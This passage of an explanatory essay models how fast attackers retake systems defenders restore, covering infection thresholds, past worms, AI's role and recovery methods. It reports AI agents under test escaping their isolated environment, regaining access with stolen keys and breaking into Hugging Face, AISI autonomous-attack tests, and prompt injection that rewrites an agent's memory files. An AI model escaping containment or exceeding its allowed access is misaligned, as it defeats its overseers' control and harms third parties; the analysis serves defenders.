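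In FlipIt, every move also succeeds. In practice, staff may restore a contaminated backup or leave a stolen password working, so the attacker keeps control. If only half of a weekly defender's rebuilds remove a daily attacker, the defender's share of time in control falls from 7% to 3.6%. Attackers fail too, and if half of a daily attacker's break-ins fail at random, an hourly defender's share rises from about 98% to 99%.

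These corrections assume that failures are random. A hidden account that staff miss in one rebuild is likely to survive the next if they follow the same procedure, so ten rebuilds may be no better than one. Similarly, an attacker whose exploit no longer works can't get back in by trying it more often.

In FlipIt, no move ends the game. A rebuild takes the server back but leaves the attacker's next break-in as easy as the last, so the game fits a server that staff keep restoring with the same flaw. Modeling a repair would require raising the attacker's move cost partway through the game. For the hijacked refrigeration controllers in France, a factory reset was a move in this game, and disconnecting the controller from the internet was a repair.

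## The race across a network

How long a rebuilt machine stays clean on a company network depends partly on how many of the machines around it are still compromised. Staff can rebuild every machine correctly and still fail to clear the network, because compromised machines keep reinfecting clean ones. *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, describes how this can start. A security team wipes the computer that raised an alert, but the attacker has already used a stolen password to move to another.

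### The infection model

Epidemiologists use the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model for diseases that leave no immunity, and computer scientists often apply it to malware. In the malware version, every machine is either infected (compromised) or susceptible (clean but still vulnerable). Infected machines infect susceptible ones at one rate, and staff repair infected machines at another. A repaired machine is immediately susceptible again.

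Suppose every machine can reach every other, a compromised machine surrounded by clean ones takes over β of them an hour, and staff repair a fraction δ of the compromised machines each hour. A compromised machine then lasts 1/δ hours on average and takes over β/δ others before staff repair it. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, call β/δ the effective strength of the infection. If it is below 1, each compromised machine takes over fewer than one other on average, and the infection dies out. If it is above 1, a small infection grows.

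The threshold helps explain why some malware never spreads. According to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), only a small fraction of the viruses known at the time had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold.

An infection above the threshold doesn't grow forever, because more and more of its attempts reach machines that are already compromised. If *i* is the compromised share of the network, new compromises happen at a rate of β*i*(1 − *i*) and repairs at a rate of δ*i*. The two rates balance when

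*i* = 1 − δ/β,

or one minus the reciprocal of the strength.

Suppose that at the hypothetical firm, with its 1,000 machines and eight-hour rebuilds, each compromised machine attacks another at random every 30 minutes and takes it over if it is clean. The strength is 8 hours divided by 30 minutes, or 16, so the model settles with 1 − 1/16, or about 94%, of the machines compromised.

| Time to rebuild a machine | Time for one compromised machine to take another | Strength | Long-run share compromised |
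|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 16 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 8 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2 | 50% |
| 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.83 | None |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 | 75% |
| 8 hours | 9 hours | 0.89 | None |

Halving the rebuild time from eight hours to four barely helps, because it leaves the firm far above the threshold.

When 94% of the machines are compromised, a clean one lasts about 32 minutes on average, and the single-system formula gives the same clean share of 6%. But on a network, the time to re-compromise (C) depends on the share of machines that are compromised. If only 1% were compromised, a clean machine would last about 50 hours.

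These are averages. In a real network of limited size, a run of lucky repairs would eventually remove even a strong infection, but with 1,000 machines and a strength of 16, this would take longer than anyone could wait. MalwareTech reports that one real worm, WannaCry, still circulates on the internet years after he disabled its ransomware.

### Which connections matter

Most networks don't connect every machine to every other. Prakash and colleagues show that, for a wide range of infection models, a network's layout affects the threshold only through the network's largest eigenvalue.

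The largest eigenvalue measures how fast the number of routes an infection could take through the network grows as the routes get longer, including routes that double back. In the long run, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by this eigenvalue on average. In a network with a high eigenvalue, an infection has many ways to reach a machine again after staff have repaired it. The strength of the infection is the eigenvalue multiplied by the infection rate along a single connection and divided by the repair rate.

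If every machine has the same number of connections, the eigenvalue equals that number. It is 999 in the firm's fully connected network and 2 in a ring, where each machine connects only to the two beside it.

An infection can persist more easily on a network with unevenly distributed connections than on an even one with the same average. If 999 machines connect only to one management server, the average machine has about two connections, as in the ring, but the eigenvalue is the square root of 999, or about 32. An infection could therefore persist on this network while spreading along each connection at about a sixteenth of the speed it would need on the ring. Without the server, the other machines have no connections and the eigenvalue is zero.

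Defenders should therefore protect or disconnect the machines whose removal lowers the eigenvalue most. These are often the ones with the most connections, but Prakash and colleagues warn that a machine with few connections can also matter if it links two tightly connected groups. An administrator's laptop that can reach both the office and factory computers might be such a machine.

MalwareTech points out that employees' computers rarely need to communicate directly with one another, so a firm can block most of that traffic. If the hypothetical firm split its network into 16 separate groups of 62 or 63 machines, and the infection rate along each remaining connection stayed the same, the strength would fall to just below 1.

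That condition may not hold. Malware that picks addresses at random would waste most of its attempts on machines it could no longer reach, but an attacker who looked for reachable machines could still take one every 30 minutes, and the strength within each group would remain close to 16. CodeRedII, a worm released in August 2001, partly used this approach. It aimed seven-eighths of its probes at addresses similar to that of the machine it was running on, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. Splitting the network would still keep an infection in one group from reaching the others.

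### Getting below the threshold

The firm could end the infection by rebuilding machines in less than 30 minutes each, but only if it had enough staff. The simple model assumes that somebody starts rebuilding every compromised machine immediately. To hold the infection at 94% with eight-hour rebuilds, staff would have to work on about 940 machines at a time and finish 117 an hour. The firm's staff can work on about 33 at a time and finish about four an hour.

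With that limit, only about two machines would be clean at any moment. After ten days, the staff would have completed 1,000 successful rebuilds, but the attacker would still hold nearly the whole network.

Faster tools might not be enough either. Suppose the firm cut a rebuild to 15 minutes, half the limit in the simple model, but staff could still work on only 33 machines at a time, or about 133 an hour. If the attacker held 50 machines, staff would repair them faster than the infection spread, and it would die out. If the attacker held 100, the infection would spread faster than staff could repair machines, and the network would settle at about 930 compromised machines. It would settle at the same number if all 1,000 were compromised when recovery began.

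The infection spreads fastest when half the machines are compromised, because there are then many attackers and many targets. At that point the firm would lose 500 machines an hour. To clear a fully compromised network by speed alone, staff would need to rebuild more than 500 machines an hour. With 33 machines in progress at a time, each rebuild could take no more than four minutes.

The firm could instead slow the spread. With eight-hour rebuilds and enough staff, it would need to cut the infection rate more than sixteenfold, so that each compromised machine took over another less than once every eight hours. If the attacker were spreading with one administrator password that worked on every computer, giving each computer a different password might achieve that.

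Staff can also make each repaired machine immune by closing the route that the attacker used. If the immunity is permanent, even a slow recovery succeeds. The hypothetical firm repairs 100 machines a day, none of them is re-infected, and the network is clean after ten days. Draief and Massoulie, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, find that when repaired machines can't catch the infection again, a small new outbreak stays small if the repair rate divided by the infection rate is greater than the largest eigenvalue.

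Temporary immunity also greatly reduces the number of machines that stay compromised, though it doesn't change the threshold. The threshold depends on what happens when only a few machines are infected, and at that stage staff have repaired too few to slow the spread. If each repair protected a machine for an average of 30 days, for example until the attacker found another flaw, the hypothetical firm would settle at about 1% compromised instead of 94%. Staff would have to rebuild about 31 machines a day, well within their capacity.

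Protecting clean machines before the infection reaches them changes the threshold. In Prakash and colleagues' model of this, the strength is proportional to the share of clean machines left unprotected. To get from 16 to below 1, the firm would need to keep more than 94% of them protected at any time.

The most reliable method is to isolate every machine at once. With no connections, the infection can't spread, so staff can take the full ten days to rebuild the machines, reconnecting each one only to others that are clean. The shortage of staff delays the recovery but doesn't make it fail. But the isolation has to be nearly complete. If staff cut off 900 machines and left 100 connected to one another, the strength among those 100 would still be about 1.6, even with enough staff to start every rebuild immediately. Complete isolation also stops all work that depends on the network, so managers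 may be reluctant to order it.

### The worm years

Between 2001 and 2004, worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, put home users and companies in this race.

On 19 July 2001, the second version of the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines running Microsoft's web-server software in less than 14 hours. It existed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it, but the machine was still vulnerable when it came back online. CAIDA reports that the worm probed machines so often that day that it infected many while their owners were installing the update that would have stopped it. Nobody counted how many restarted machines it infected again, though CAIDA thinks there could have been many.

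The Slammer worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft had released a fix. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

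Slammer spread so quickly because the whole worm fitted into one small packet of data, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. The machine could therefore send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Code Red, by contrast, had to open a connection to each target first.

Based on the doubling times, defenders relying on repair alone would have had to clean each infected machine within about 12 seconds on average to stop Slammer's early growth, compared with 53 minutes for Code Red. The hypothetical firm's attacker, at one machine every 30 minutes, is closer in speed to Code Red.

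Many networks began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered a quick response. The blocking reduced congestion but did not limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable one. The researchers concluded that defences against worms this fast had to be automatic.

### Survival time

Anyone who installed Windows on a new computer in those years had a similar problem. The computer needed updates to be safe from worms, but it had to go online to get them.

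The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks from volunteers, estimated that an unpatched computer would survive online for about 40 minutes in June 2003 and 16 minutes in August 2004, according to CRN's *Unpatched PC 'Survival Time' Just 16 Minutes*. The center said downloading the critical updates would take longer than 16 minutes.

The center monitored unused internet addresses and timed how often unsolicited traffic reached them, rather than measuring infections directly, according to a news report on the Information Security News mailing list. It reasoned that if most of that traffic came from worms, the next probe would infect an unpatched computer at such an address. But a worm that attacks a database flaw does nothing to a home computer without a database. Some internet providers also blocked the traffic that popular worms used, so their customers' computers lasted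 longer. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute later wrote in DShield's *Why Your Firewall Will Kill You* that the survival-time graph was not exactly his favourite piece of data.

Estimates of how long an unpatched computer survived online depended heavily on the method. *Survival Time on the Internet* (Hutcheson, 2008) gave about four minutes, but German researchers who used decoy computers found an average of 16 hours, according to Slashdot's *Estimating the Time-To-Own of an Unpatched Windows PC*. O'Reilly's *Four Minutes to Infection?* calls the four-minute figure "total rubbish" and points out that SANS sells security training. Decoys can miss attacks on flaws they don't imitate, so 16 hours may be too long. But if that average is even roughly right, most computers in 2008 had time to download their updates.

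The finding from 2004 is therefore plausible for a computer connected directly to the internet without a firewall, but the 16 minutes is an estimate of the time between probes. In *How to patch a new system without getting infected*, written while the Sasser worm was spreading, Microsoft tells users to disconnect the computer, install Windows, turn on the firewall and only then connect to download updates. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Windows XP* (2003) gives similar instructions.

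A firewall made the download time much less important. It rejected connections that the computer hadn't asked for, so worms of this kind couldn't reach the vulnerable software before the update fixed it. The computer could still download updates from Microsoft, because it had started that connection itself.

Network Computing reported that Windows XP's firewall was off by default. Service Pack 2, a large update in 2004, turned it on by default. SANS Institute's *Windows Vista*, a later guide, calls this a very significant improvement, particularly for home users. In the model's terms, the firewall cut the infection rate, so repairs no longer had to keep up with the worms. Attackers then turned to methods that a firewall doesn't block, such as web pages that infect visitors' computers.

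### An attacker who adapts

The SIS model, in which an attack speeds up with every machine it takes, suits worms better than human intruders. Each copy of a worm looks for new victims, while a person working by hand can use only a few machines at a time. If one intruder could retake a machine every 30 minutes, however many they already held, they would retake 48 a day while the hypothetical firm's staff rebuilt 100, and the firm would be clean after about 19 days. Whether the firm can clear its network therefore depends heavily on how much of the attack is automated.

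An intruder who chooses targets can also do better than the model predicts. The model's attacker picks machines at random, but a real one may attack a domain controller first. Defenders who cut most of the connections between laptops would gain little if all the laptops still trusted a compromised directory.

The repair rate applies only if staff know which machines to repair. An intruder who waits on 20 machines while staff rebuild the other 980 can start spreading again after the team has gone home. During the rebuild, an observer would see the number of infected machines fall and might conclude that the infection was below the threshold.

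Outside attackers can also restart an infection after it has died out. Da and colleagues account for this by modelling attacks from compromised neighbours separately from attacks from elsewhere, such as malicious websites. Staying below the threshold limits the damage from each break-in but doesn't prevent break-ins. At a strength of 0.5, one break-in leads to an average of two compromised machines, including the first, and at 0.9 it leads to an average of ten.

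An intruder may change method when the old one stops working, so the infection and repair rates can change during the recovery. *GTI-mSEMP Framework* (Hossain, Calboreanu and Wilson, 2026) simulates this for a wireless sensor network whose defenders have a fixed budget. When the defenders moved resources to wherever the infection was growing, they left gaps elsewhere that the attacker could exploit, which prolonged the outbreak. The simulation assumes an attacker who can switch targets instantly and predict how the defenders will divide their resources, so it probably exaggerates how well a real intruder would do.

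## How fast attackers return, and what AI changes

Nearly all published figures on attackers' speed describe first intrusions. The best known is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

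CrowdStrike sells products that detect intruders, so it benefits when customers believe attackers are fast. An average breakout time also leaves out every intruder who never reached another machine.

### What changes on a second visit

The time to re-compromise (C) has four stages. The attacker notices the lost access and decides to come back, finds a route, uses it to get in, and then moves to the restored system. Breakout time covers only the last stage.

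Suppose an attacker needs two days to notice, 20 days to find a new route, an hour to get in and 29 minutes to reach the restored server. C is then just over 22 days. If the last stage took only 27 seconds, the fastest time CrowdStrike has recorded, C would shrink by less than half an hour.

A returning attacker already knows the network and may still have passwords. The Lynx ransomware attacker, who had probably bought an administrator's password, reached a domain controller in ten minutes. But staff who have just recovered from an attack may have closed the old route and be watching more closely. If the old route is still open, the attacker can repeat what worked, so the second intrusion should probably take no longer than the first. Breakout times don't measure how long the attacker will need to find a new route if staff have closed the old one.

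Most evidence about attackers returning comes from single cases. The gap between restoration and the next attack was a few hours at CDK, about a day at the automotive supplier and eighteen days at Aqua. These gaps don't measure how fast the attackers could have returned, because Aqua's attacker had a working credential all along and CDK's may never have left.

The fastest re-infections happen without a human attacker returning. *Jomangy*, by the security vendor Cyble, describes malware that infects FreePBX, software for running office telephone systems, and makes calls at the victim's expense. The malware sets up six mechanisms that repair one another, including scheduled tasks, login scripts and protected copies of itself. Cyble says that if staff remove five, the remaining one restores the whole infection within minutes. Ordinary scripts can do this, and AI could hardly improve on it because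 C is already zero.

### From a published fix to a working attack

An attacker who has lost every password and foothold needs another flaw to get back in, and newly disclosed flaws are an obvious choice. The most recent large example is PHP2Shell, the nickname for two flaws in PHP that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. PHP is the programming language used by nearly 70% of websites whose server language is known. Its developers released fixes for both flaws on 21 October 2026.

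News of the flaws had leaked the day before, and one of the research firms that found them had mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that tools named after the flaws were scanning the internet more than nine hours before the fixes came out. By midday on 22 October, Fastly, which sells protection for websites, had stored about 250,000 requests from such tools. About a third were labelled as defensive checks. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that, according to the PHP Foundation, the exploit code then in circulation did not work, so much of the rest was probably harmless too.

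Amazon later traced the first exploitation attempt to 17 October, and decoy servers recorded the first confirmed break-in on 24 October, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a sponsored article by a Czech hosting company. The time from disclosure to exploitation was therefore minus four days if attempts count and about three days if only confirmed break-ins do. Successful attacks on firewalls, discovered later, shorten the second figure to two or three days. The second figure is more useful for C, because a failed attempt doesn't compromise anything.

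AI helped to find these flaws. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which cites WIRED. In August 2026 the research company Calif built working exploits using AI tools and its own expertise. OpenAI and the Google-owned security company Wiz then found the flaws independently, also with AI. These teams had skilled staff and were trying to get the flaws fixed, but a criminal group with similar tools and skills could search the same way. This is therefore good evidence that AI can shorten the search for a new route.

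AI may also help attackers identify a flaw faster once a fix is released. In Khaleej Times' *UAE firms race to patch AI-discovered PHP flaw* (2026), an executive at Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, says that attackers compare the old code with the new to work out the flaw, and that AI makes this quick. He gives no timings, but the AI agents that Google's analysts found on an attacker's server were comparing code in this way.

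Defenders' speed varied much more than attackers'. Webglobe, the Czech hosting company, updated the supported versions of PHP across its 1,200 servers in about three hours, but the oldest versions took until the end of the next day. About a week after the fix, 32.5 million PHP services were still running susceptible versions, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. Some of those may have been safe because distributors had added the fix to older versions. Another Tenable researcher told Khaleej Times that systems on discontinued versions might wait weeks or months for a fix, or never get one. A recovering firm could also lose the fix by restoring a server from a September backup.

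### The firewall intrusions of October 2026

Dream, a cybersecurity company, reconstructed one of the first successful PHP2Shell campaigns from logs and tools it recovered from the attackers. Dream is the only source for the details, which several news outlets have repeated.

The attackers first used a search engine for internet-connected devices to list about 19,000 Palo Alto Networks firewalls. They identified the software version on about 5,000 of these and chose 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to Clubic's *PHP2Shell*. They broke into 24 of the targets in automated attacks on 23 and 24 October. They also took over an internal management server, for a total of 25 systems.

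Dream says the whole chain, from the first connection to a lasting backdoor with full control, takes less than 15 minutes (TechRadar, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, 2026). The PHP flaws gave the attackers limited access, and they used a separate Linux flaw, public since May, to get full control. The 15 minutes doesn't include choosing the targets or building the exploit, which had to match the memory layout of each software version. It measures the third stage of C, getting in, when the attacker has everything ready. If the owner of one of these firewalls had restored it without fixing the flaw, the same attackers could have retaken it within 15 minutes of deciding to try.

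They might also have failed. Kfir Fleischer, who leads Dream's research, told Cybernews that only about 10% of attempts succeeded and that most failures were timeouts. Since 24 is exactly a tenth of 240, he may have been counting targets rather than attempts. If each attempt took 15 minutes and had an independent 10% chance of success, a returning attacker would need ten attempts on average, or two and a half hours. But if the other 216 firewalls resisted because of how their owners had set them up, repeating the same exploit against them would keep failing.

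On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only installed a backdoor. The other two belonged to one organisation linked to the US government. One stopped responding soon after the break-in, but the attackers tunnelled through the other into the internal network, where they took over the management server and stole an Active Directory password. They began a broader attack on the directory within hours of the first compromise. Dream could not establish whether that attack succeeded.

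According to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*, installing the PHP fix won't remove the backdoors. The attackers can therefore return to the other 22 firewalls whenever they choose unless the owners find the backdoors.

The role of AI is unclear. Dream found Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and an attack platform set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It also found about 40 scripts, some with the uniform formatting and comments typical of AI-written code, but no direct evidence that AI created the exploits or carried out the attacks. TechRadar thinks the campaign was probably not AI-powered. The 15-minute figure is best read as the speed of a well-prepared automated attack, which people may have built with or without AI.

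### Tests on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far AI models can carry out a cyberattack on their own. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network that a model must complete 32 steps to take over fully. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

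By May the best model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The same model also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 in an earlier AISI evaluation covered by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

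With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes between the best April and May results about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI said it could not tell from its results how models would perform against defended company systems. It also published no timings for the April attempts, so the results are evidence of how often a model can take over such a network but not of how quickly. Returning to a restored network would be harder in one way, because staff would probably be on the lookout, but an attacker with a stolen administrator password could skip many of the 32 steps.

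Another AISI exercise took place in a defended cloud environment. Over two weeks, staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise was not an attack test. People directed the search, and nobody tried to stop it. Still, AISI's security staff had not known about the impersonation flaw, and an attacker looking for a new way into a restored network needs to find only one like it.

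### Agents that regained access

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability when they escaped their isolated environment. About 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

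The agents had already lost and regained access once on OpenAI's own network. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that they had taken over an internal server that supplied them with software packages. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through the same service, this time using a previously unknown flaw. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists the rebuilt server under 8 July.

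C was therefore about a day at most, although staff had done much of what a careful recovery requires. An outside attacker would have found returning harder. OpenAI itself restarted the agents inside its network and supplied their computing power, so they didn't have to notice that they had lost access or break in from outside.

Agents regained administrator access on 19 July in a simpler way. They found key material that earlier agents had stolen and left in the server's storage. The key still worked, so they used it to create a new administrator token. Any attacker who found the key could have done the same.

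Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions no regained access, but the company published it on 16 July, days after the attack, and many of the agents' test runs had already ended by then. The case is therefore poor evidence of whether the agents could have got back in.

### Hutchins's case against "machine speed"

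Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, argued in September 2026 that AI has changed the speed of attacks very little. He has spent more than a decade studying criminals' servers and tools, and he thinks security vendors exaggerate the threat to sell AI products.

He points out that language models are a slow form of automation. The leading ones process between 30 and 400 tokens a second, so they are far slower than a worm like Slammer. He thinks a simple script could handle the usual path from one compromised computer to a whole network, and that criminals haven't written one because they already succeed by hand. This argument is persuasive for routes the attacker knows in advance. But the script fails if staff have closed every route its author thought of. The attacker then needs either a language model or a person to find a new route, and people are slow too.

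Hutchins also observes that CrowdStrike's average breakout time has been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but that doesn't establish that AI made them faster. Hutchins is right that the evidence linking AI to shorter breakout times is weak. But the trend doesn't show what AI will do next, because it ends in 2025 and the models that completed AISI's simulation came out in 2026.

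The AISI test result he used was out of date when he published. He cites April's 3 successes in 10 attempts and estimates that each attempt cost between $2,500 and $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. He says a criminal could hire several people for that money. But AISI had reported 6 successes in 10 by May. If the cost per attempt stayed the same, each success would cost about $4,000 to $21,000. His objection that the network was undefended still applies.

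Hutchins considers AI-automated attacks extremely rare, and most of the evidence from October and November is consistent with that. Investigators found no sign of AI in the attacks on refrigerators, and its role in the firewall intrusions is unproven. However, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an AI-assisted operation that exploited many victims and collected their credentials for cloud, payment, database and login services. The Hugging Face breach, which Hutchins's essay doesn't discuss, is also evidence of what AI agents can do against a real company, though no criminal was behind it.

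His strongest argument is that defenders are slow to act after an alarm. In many organisations, other departments have to agree before anyone cuts off a machine or locks an account, and that can take days. If those steps take 30 minutes and the attacker breaks out in 29, the attacker wins even if an AI system assesses the alert instantly. He adds that staff often leave stolen credentials active to avoid disrupting work, which lets an evicted attacker back in. The response to the PHP2Shell disclosure supports his argument, since a fix was available on the first day but millions of services still appeared to lack it a week later.

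If defenders need days, an attacker gains little by cutting breakout time from 29 minutes to five. Hutchins's argument is weaker for a firm that finishes its repairs before the attacker returns, because the attacker then has to find a new way in.

### Which parts of C AI could shorten

| Stage of a return | What sets its length now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and deciding | The attacker's attention and motives | More victims watched at once, but not the motive |
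| Finding a route | Whether the old one is open and, if not, the search for another | A much shorter search |
| Getting in | How reliably the exploit works | Failed attempts corrected sooner |
| Reaching the restored system | The attacker's privileges and the network's layout | Some time saved from a stage that is often already short |

AI could save attackers the most time in the search for another flaw. Suppose an attacker takes one day to notice the lost access, 20 days to find a new flaw and one day to get in and reach the restored server. C is then 22 days, and if each restoration takes ten days, the server is clean 69% of the time. If AI cuts the search to two days, C falls to four days and the clean share to 29%. If staff had left the original flaw open, the attacker would not need to search, so C would be two days and the clean share 17%, with or without AI. As a firm closes more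 of the old routes, its remaining protection depends more on how long this search takes.

The 20-day and two-day figures are invented. The PHP flaws and OpenAI's July tests make a large reduction plausible, but researchers did not time a person and an AI system on the same search in either case.

AI could also make retries more likely to succeed, because a model can read the error from a failed exploit and change the next attempt. Persistence helped in AISI's April test, where success kept rising as the token budget grew from 10 million to 100 million. It may help less on a monitored network, where each failed attempt gives staff another chance to notice the attacker.

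The third way AI might save attackers time is by working on many targets at once. The firewall attackers went beyond the firewall at only one organisation and left backdoors on 22 other firewalls. They may have had no interest in the rest, or too few people to pursue them. If they were short of people, AI agents could have followed up every break-in at the same time, and no victim would have gained time while the attackers were busy with another.

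The same applies inside a single network. The hypothetical firm's staff rebuild 100 machines a day. One intruder retaking a machine every 30 minutes would retake only 48 a day, but three agents working at that pace would retake 144. They could do so only while they had a route to the rebuilt machines, and each agent would cost money to run and create more activity for defenders to detect.

AI does not shorten a delay that the attacker wants. A spy may leave a working password unused for months to avoid discovery, and a criminal who has sold the stolen data may have no reason to return.

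## Methods of restoration that do not depend on speed alone

A firm that can't rebuild its systems faster than an attacker returns can keep them out of the attacker's reach until the rebuild is finished, or lengthen the time to re-compromise (C) by removing the ways back in. It can also rebuild servers before anyone suspects an attack, which shortens the time to restore (R) for unnoticed intrusions.

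| Method | What it changes | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated recovery environment | The attacker's reach | Spare equipment, and a wait for normal service | Malware that staff carry in, or a forgotten connection |
| Protected backups | The attacker's reach | Storage, and the loss of recent work | An intruder who arrived before the oldest copy |
| Cancelling all credentials first | C | Programs stop until they get new ones | A credential that staff don't know about |
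| Closing the entry route | C | Investigation, and sometimes a lost function | Another open route |
| Replacement from signed images | R | Keeping every image up to date | A compromised build server or signing key |
| Scheduled recovery | R | Several servers doing the work of one | An attack that takes many servers at once |
| Different software at each rebuild | C | More complex builds and testing | Stolen passwords and design flaws |
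| Rebuilding on suspicion | R | Good monitoring | An intruder who sets off few alerts |

### Rebuilding in an isolated network

An isolated recovery environment is a network cut off from production and the attacker, where staff rebuild systems and check them before use. Staff first equip it with separate switches, servers and administrator accounts. None of these accounts may come from the compromised directory, because whoever controls that directory could use them if a connection opened. Staff then bring in trusted installation files and copies of the firm's data through one machine that scans everything. They rebuild the directory, using the forest-recovery procedure on a Windows network, and then the machines that depend on it. They test each business service as a whole and connect it to users once everything it relies on has passed its checks.

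The attacker's speed doesn't matter while machines are being restored on an isolated network, because the attacker can't reach them. On an open network, an intruder who can retake a machine every 30 minutes has time for 480 attempts during a ten-day recovery.

Isolation doesn't shorten the rebuild, so employees may wait longer for their first working systems. It also requires spare equipment, since investigators may need the old machines as evidence. A firm can reduce the wait by reconnecting one service at a time, but it has to choose the services carefully. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) reviews research, official guidance and public incident reports on ransomware in manufacturing, and identifies nine ways recoveries fail. In one, a factory has working servers but still can't schedule work, log in its operators or release finished products.

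Chiu recommends restoring the smallest set of trusted systems, accounts, data and supplier connections that allows limited but valid production. Staff would also keep written evidence for each decision to restart, including where the restored copy came from, how they checked it for compromise, which accounts they trust and what risks remain. These records wouldn't prove a system clean, but managers would have to see more than a running server before approving its return. The review didn't estimate how common each kind of failure is or test the proposal in a real factory.

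Isolation fails if staff bring the attacker into the isolated network, for example through a contaminated backup or an administrator's laptop that connects to both networks. If the two networks share a host for virtual machines, an attacker who controls the host may not need a network connection at all. Isolation also ends when the system goes back into service, and an attacker can compromise it again the same day if it still accepts a stolen password.

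### Keeping backups out of the attacker's reach

A backup is safe only if an intruder cannot take over any account that can delete or change it. On many networks, each server sends its own copies to the backup store, so it holds a password for that store. Having the backup system log in to the servers and collect the copies is safer, because a compromised server then has no such password. The backup system should have its own administrator accounts, kept outside the company's directory. Some storage blocks the deletion of a copy before a set date, even by an administrator. A disk that staff disconnect and lock away also protects against flaws in the storage software.

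Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested the value of this separation in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*. A self-hosted AI agent is a program on the user's own computer that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It keeps its memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files, and it has to change some of them as it works. An attacker who hides commands in a document the agent reads may get it to rewrite those files, which can influence what it does in later sessions.

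The researchers saved a copy of the agent's files, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and tried to restore them. After an ordinary attack, restoration worked whether the backup belonged to the agent's own user account or to a separate, protected one. When the attack also tried to destroy the backups, restoration worked only from the protected account. In a further test with protected backups, the researchers recovered from all eight attacks, and the restored files were identical to the saved ones.

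Every successful restoration also erased the legitimate change, because it was newer than the copy. In 236 ordinary sessions, the median session changed one of the agent's files, so restoring an older copy will often lose real work. Blocking changes was no better, because three controls that stopped all six methods the researchers tried for altering the agent's memory file also stopped approved updates.

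In these tests the researchers knew which copy was clean. A real user would have to work that out, and the detection results suggest this would be hard. A tool that compared files before and after each session flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but also 32 of 60 ordinary sessions. A more selective method raised only three false alarms in the 60 ordinary sessions, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those. An owner who relied on the first tool would get false alarms in about half of ordinary sessions and would still not know how far back to go to find a clean copy.

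A company may have no clean backup to restore if an intruder arrived before its oldest backup was made. Keeping backups for longer helps but takes more storage, and a clean backup from three months ago may be of little use to a company that takes orders every day.

### Cancelling credentials before issuing new ones

If staff replace stolen credentials gradually, the attacker may be able to copy the new ones as they arrive, as may have happened with Trivy. Staff can prevent this by cancelling all the old credentials before issuing any new ones.

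Staff begin by listing every password, key and token the intruder could have reached, including those that programs use. At an agreed time they cancel all of them. They also end every open session, because many services leave a user logged in after a password change. They then try some of the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. They create new ones only after this check, on a machine the attacker has never controlled, and hand them out in order of importance.

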